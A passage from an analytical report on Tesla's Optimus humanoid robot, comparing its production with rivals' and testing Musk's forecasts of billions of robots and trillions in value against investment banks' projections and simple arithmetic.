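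Even the counts for 2025 are rough. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, about 30% more than Omdia's estimate. Tesla had built a few hundred robots by July 2025, already more than Omdia's figure for Tesla for the whole year. Both Tesla figures could be right, because robots that the company keeps count as output but may not count as shipments.

Unitree's G1 is also smaller than Optimus, at about 1.3 metres tall and about 35 kilograms, and went on sale from $16,000. Many of Unitree's customers are laboratories and universities, which can use a robot that walks well but has limited hands. High shipments therefore show that a company can build and sell humanoids in quantity, but not that it has solved the problems with hands that are holding Optimus back.

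Figure, an American company, is closer to Tesla in its aims. By May 2026 its factory was making one robot an hour and had shipped more than 350, according to Smartotics (2026), a small robotics blog relaying the company's figures. One an hour is 40 robots in a 40-hour week, or 168 if the factory never stops. Tesla was then making a few dozen a week, so the two were probably producing at similar rates until Tesla increased production over the summer.

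Figure has also published evidence of useful work, reporting in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This is Figure's own account of one repetitive task, but Tesla hasn't published anything comparable. Figure also said that the robots' hardware failed most often in the forearm. A rival with a different design had trouble in the same part of the body, which suggests that Tesla's delays come more from the difficulty of the problem than from mistakes specific to Tesla.

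Lambert judged in October that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng were at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that nobody was close. He gave no production counts for either. Boston Dynamics said in January 2026 that it had committed that year's supply of its Atlas robot to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, so supplying Hyundai is closer to Tesla using its own robots than to selling them on the open market.

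## Long-range forecasts: more robots than people, and most of Tesla's value

Musk expects the world to have ten billion humanoids by 2040. At a million robots a year, the Fremont line would need 10,000 years to build that many. His long-range forecasts go far beyond any factory Tesla has planned. Most have no date, so nobody can yet check them against results, but one can work out what would have to happen for them to come true.

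### The forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Musk gave his most detailed forecast at Tesla's annual meeting in Texas on 13 June 2024. According to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript*, he was confident that humanoid robots would outnumber people, and that there would be more than 10 billion of them, probably 20 billion or more. He thought makers would eventually build about a billion a year, and that Tesla would have at least a tenth of that market. He called Optimus "literally a $25 trillion market cap situation".

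That figure was for the robot alone. Musk valued self-driving at another $5 trillion to $7 trillion, which would make Tesla worth at least $30 trillion, more than three times the top valuation target in his 2025 pay award. The Standard's *Musk primes Tesla faithfuls for Optimus* pointed out that he gave no time frame for the profits behind the forecast.

Musk predicted at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there would be at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040, priced at $20,000 to $25,000 each, according to Bangkok Post's *Musk*. In January 2025 he told investors that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue, Fortune (2025) reported. His June 2024 figures implied only $2 trillion a year, from 100 million robots at $20,000 each.

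On 1 September 2025, Musk said that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Will Derive 80% of Its Value From Optimus Robot, Musk Says* (2025). His 2024 figures were similar, with Optimus making up about 80% of the combined value of robots and self-driving.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that "there'll be more robots than people", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He was describing what he called the benign scenario and gave no year. When asked later in the conversation to look 10 or 20 years ahead on AI and space, he said he didn't know what would happen in 10 years. By September he was forecasting that a billion humanoids would outproduce all of humanity within a decade, according to Phillips's *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (2026).

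At the December 2026 meeting, Musk estimated that about 80% of Tesla's long-run revenue would come from Optimus, 15% from the Cybercab and 5% from everything else. He stressed that these figures were rough, Cailian Press (财联社) reported.

The 80% of value and the 80% of revenue are different forecasts. Revenue is what customers pay in a year, while value is what investors would pay for all of a business's future profits. If Optimus brought in 80% of Tesla's revenue at a 10% profit margin, and everything else had a 30% margin, Optimus would earn 57% of the profit. At the December meeting Musk also said that Tesla's value would come mainly from Optimus, according to 东方财富网, but the percentages he gave were for revenue.

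### Why Musk expects so many robots

Musk began his argument at Davos by defining economic output as the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots. He expects nearly everyone to want a robot to watch children, look after pets or care for elderly parents when there are too few young people to do it. In his view, demand would run out only when people could no longer think of anything to ask for.

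This part of the argument is fairly strong if the robots are cheap and capable. A $20,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2 an hour, before electricity and repairs. At that price, people would pay for a lot of work that nobody does today. But a robot whose hands wear out in a month, or that needs an engineer nearby, would cost far more.

On the supply side, Musk told the December meeting that teams of robots could build houses, repair cars and make more robots, leading to a "robot explosion", according to *马斯克股东会上：Optimus或贡献特斯拉80%收入* (2026), a brief report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. He thought companies good at AI and robotics could become worth more than the whole US economy.

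Robots that build robots would remove a shortage of labour, but a shortage of gears, not labour, now limits Optimus production. Musk has also said that the existing semiconductor industry could not supply enough chips for Optimus in the long run. Tesla's planned chip factory, Terafab, is not due to reach volume production until late 2028.

Electricity could also become a limit. If ten billion robots each drew 300 watts for half the day, they would use 1,500 gigawatts on average, three times the figure Musk gave at Davos for the entire United States. Robots might eventually help build the power stations and chip plants, but only once they can do skilled work unsupervised.

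The September forecast also requires each robot to do much more work than a person. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so a billion robots could match their labour only if each did the work of 3.6 people. Assuming people work 40 hours a week, a robot working at human speed would need 144 of the week's 168 hours to do that. Faster robots could work fewer hours, but Optimus is not yet known to be faster than people at any job.

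Phillips saw a contradiction between this forecast and Musk's promise of tens of thousands of new jobs in Austin. Both can be true for a while, because people have to build the first robots.

### The $25 trillion case

Musk's 2024 arithmetic is correct. If Tesla built 100 million robots a year for $10,000 each and sold them for $20,000, it would earn $10,000 on each, or $1 trillion a year. At 20 to 25 times annual profit, that business would be worth $20 trillion to $25 trillion.

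The $10,000 profit per robot is the assumption that matters most. Halving the number of robots would halve the value, but so would cutting the price by a quarter, to $15,000. Musk also counted everything above the manufacturing cost as profit, although Tesla would have to pay for research, sales, repairs and tax out of it.

Competition makes such a high margin harder to believe. In Musk's scenario, other companies build 900 million robots a year, and many would presumably be willing to undercut Tesla. If Tesla kept 10% of the price instead of half, it would earn $2,000 per robot. The same 100 million robots would then support a value of $4 trillion to $5 trillion, a fifth of what Musk described.

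Tesla has not yet shown that it can reach the $10,000 cost either. 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026 that the cost of making Optimus was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, which Tesla sells from $29,990. Unless the Cybercab costs far less to make than it sells for, Optimus still costs well over $10,000. Musk's figure was for production on a very large scale, so a higher cost now doesn't refute it.

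### Ten billion robots by 2040

Even a million humanoids in 2028, from all makers combined, would require fast growth. Yicai reported in November 2026 that output could pass 100,000 in 2026. If that is close to the world total, production would have to more than triple in each of the next two years to reach a million.

From there, output would have to slightly more than double every year for twelve years to reach ten billion robots by the end of 2040. Makers would build about 5 billion in 2040 alone, or 50 times the number of cars the world makes in a year. At $20,000 each, that year's robots would cost about $100 trillion, not far below the current annual output of the world economy. These figures hold only if no robot wears out before the end of 2040.

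The 2040 date is also hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier forecast that output would eventually be about a billion a year. If output levelled off there, makers would have to reach a billion a year by about 2031 to build ten billion by 2040. Starting from a million in 2028, output would have to grow tenfold every year for three years.

This forecast can be checked well before 2040. On the doubling path, makers would build about 4 million humanoids in 2030 and 145 million in 2035. If production falls well short of those numbers, ten billion robots by 2040 would be very unlikely, though the total could still be reached later.

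### 80% of Tesla's revenue

Tesla's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $112 billion a year, nearly all of it from businesses that Musk puts in the last 5%. If those businesses stayed the same size and became 5% of the total, Tesla's annual revenue would be about $2.2 trillion, including $1.8 trillion from Optimus. At Musk's Riyadh prices, Tesla would have to sell 72 million to 90 million robots a year, roughly seven to eight times the planned capacity of Fremont and Texas combined.

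However, Optimus's share of revenue depends partly on the size of Tesla's other businesses, so it doesn't predict how large the Optimus business will be. If the other businesses shrank by half, Optimus could reach 80% with half as many robots. Some shrinkage is plausible, since Tesla has already stopped making two of its cars.

Optimus would need to bring in much less than that to provide most of Tesla's revenue. If both plants ran at full capacity and Tesla sold all 11 million robots at $20,000 to $25,000 each, Optimus would bring in $220 billion to $275 billion a year. That would be about two-thirds to 70% of Tesla's revenue if its current businesses stayed the same size, leaving out the Cybercab. The $1.8 trillion figure is higher mostly because Musk claims that everything Tesla sells now will shrink to a twentieth of the company's revenue.

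### What the banks expect

Five large investment banks published forecasts for humanoids in 2024 and 2025, before Tesla started its high-volume line. All five expect far fewer robots than Musk does, but they disagree widely with one another.

| Bank | Published | Number of humanoids | Market size or unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 250,000 shipped in 2030; 1.4 million in 2035 | $38 billion in 2035 |
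| Citi | 2024 | 648 million in use by 2050 | $7 trillion by 2050 |
| Bank of America | 2025 | 1 million shipped in 2030; 3 billion in use by 2060 | Parts cost falling from $35,000 to $13,000–17,000 by the early 2030s |
| UBS | 2025 | 2 million in use by 2035; 300 million by 2050 | $1.4–1.7 trillion in 2050 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 13 million in use by 2035; about 1 billion by 2050 | About $5 trillion in 2050 |

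The forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. Goldman's figures are for robots shipped in a single year, while UBS, Citi and Morgan Stanley count all the robots in use. The end dates also range from 2035 to 2060, and at the growth rates they predict, a decade makes a large difference. Morgan Stanley's market estimate includes supply chains, repair and maintenance as well as the robots.

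Other differences are real. For 2030, Bank of America expects four times as many shipments as Goldman. For 2050, Morgan Stanley expects more than three times as many robots in use as UBS. Morgan Stanley's and UBS's revenue forecasts differ by about the same factor, and both work out at roughly $5,000 a year for each robot in use. So these two banks disagree mainly about how many robots people will buy, rather than how much revenue each will bring in.

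The biggest open question is whether humanoids will enter homes. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of them to do industrial and commercial work in 2050, with only about 80 million in households. Bank of America expects about two-thirds of the 3 billion humanoids it forecasts to be in homes. Excluding household robots, both banks forecast about a billion humanoids, though for years a decade apart. Musk's forecasts depend even more on households, since he expects everyone on Earth to own a robot.

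Price is part of the reason. Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid in rich countries cost about $200,000 in 2024 and would cost $50,000 by 2050. Few families would pay that much. Bank of America expects the parts to cost $13,000 to $17,000, in which case a robot could cost about as much as a cheap car. But a low price won't be enough if families can't trust the robot around children or if it can't learn its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Morgan Stanley expects adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s.

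The banks have also raised their forecasts. Goldman first expected a market of $6 billion, then raised its forecast for 2035 to $38 billion. It quadrupled its forecast for shipments, partly because the cost of making the robots had fallen by about 40%. Within a year, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the United States in 2050 from 63 million robots to 78 million. These revisions are some evidence that the technology was improving faster than analysts had expected. They also show how uncertain the forecasts are, since there is little reason to trust the new figure to within a factor of two after a sixfold change.

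Musk's revenue split would be hard to achieve at Tesla's present size, even if the high market forecasts are right. Optimus would need $1.8 trillion in revenue, which is more than the entire market UBS forecasts for 2050 and over a third of the market Morgan Stanley forecasts. The doubling path to ten billion robots would require about 100 times as many shipments in 2035 as Goldman expects.

### Optimus in Tesla's share price

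Analysts usually value Optimus as part of a sum-of-the-parts valuation, which adds up separate values for each of Tesla's businesses. For a business with almost no sales, they have to guess its profits many years ahead. They then reduce that figure because the money would arrive late, if at all.

Morgan Stanley first included Optimus in its valuation of Tesla in December 2025, when it set a target price of $425 a share and attributed $60 of that, or 14%, to the robot. Across all of Tesla's shares, that comes to roughly $200 billion, about 1% of the value Musk described in 2024.

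Analysts can be optimistic about Tesla without assigning a high value to Optimus. At the 2024 meeting, Musk praised an analysis by ARK Invest, an investment firm known for its very high Tesla price targets. He recalled that ARK valued Tesla at more than $5 trillion on self-driving alone, without counting Optimus. JPMorgan, a longstanding sceptic, had a price target of $150 a share in late 2025, about a third of the market price. A target that low leaves little room for a valuable robot business, however JPMorgan calculated it.

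These firms all have financial interests connected to Tesla or Musk. ARK's funds own Tesla shares, so ARK gains when other investors accept its case. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan trade the shares for clients, and Morgan Stanley also helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter. These interests don't all favor a high target price, as JPMorgan's low one shows, but they are a reason to look at a model's assumptions before its target.

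Working backwards from a valuation shows what those assumptions must be. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year should pay $200 billion today for a business certain to be worth about $760 billion in 2040. If that business were valued at 20 times its annual profit, it would have to earn $38 billion a year. It could do that by selling 3.8 million robots a year at a profit of $10,000 each, or 19 million at $2,000 each.

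The same $200 billion could also represent a 4% chance that Optimus will be worth $20 trillion in 2040 and a 96% chance that it will be worth nothing. A modest success and a very long shot can therefore justify the same price today. The valuation can't show which is more likely, because the analyst has to start by assuming how many robots Tesla will sell and at what profit.
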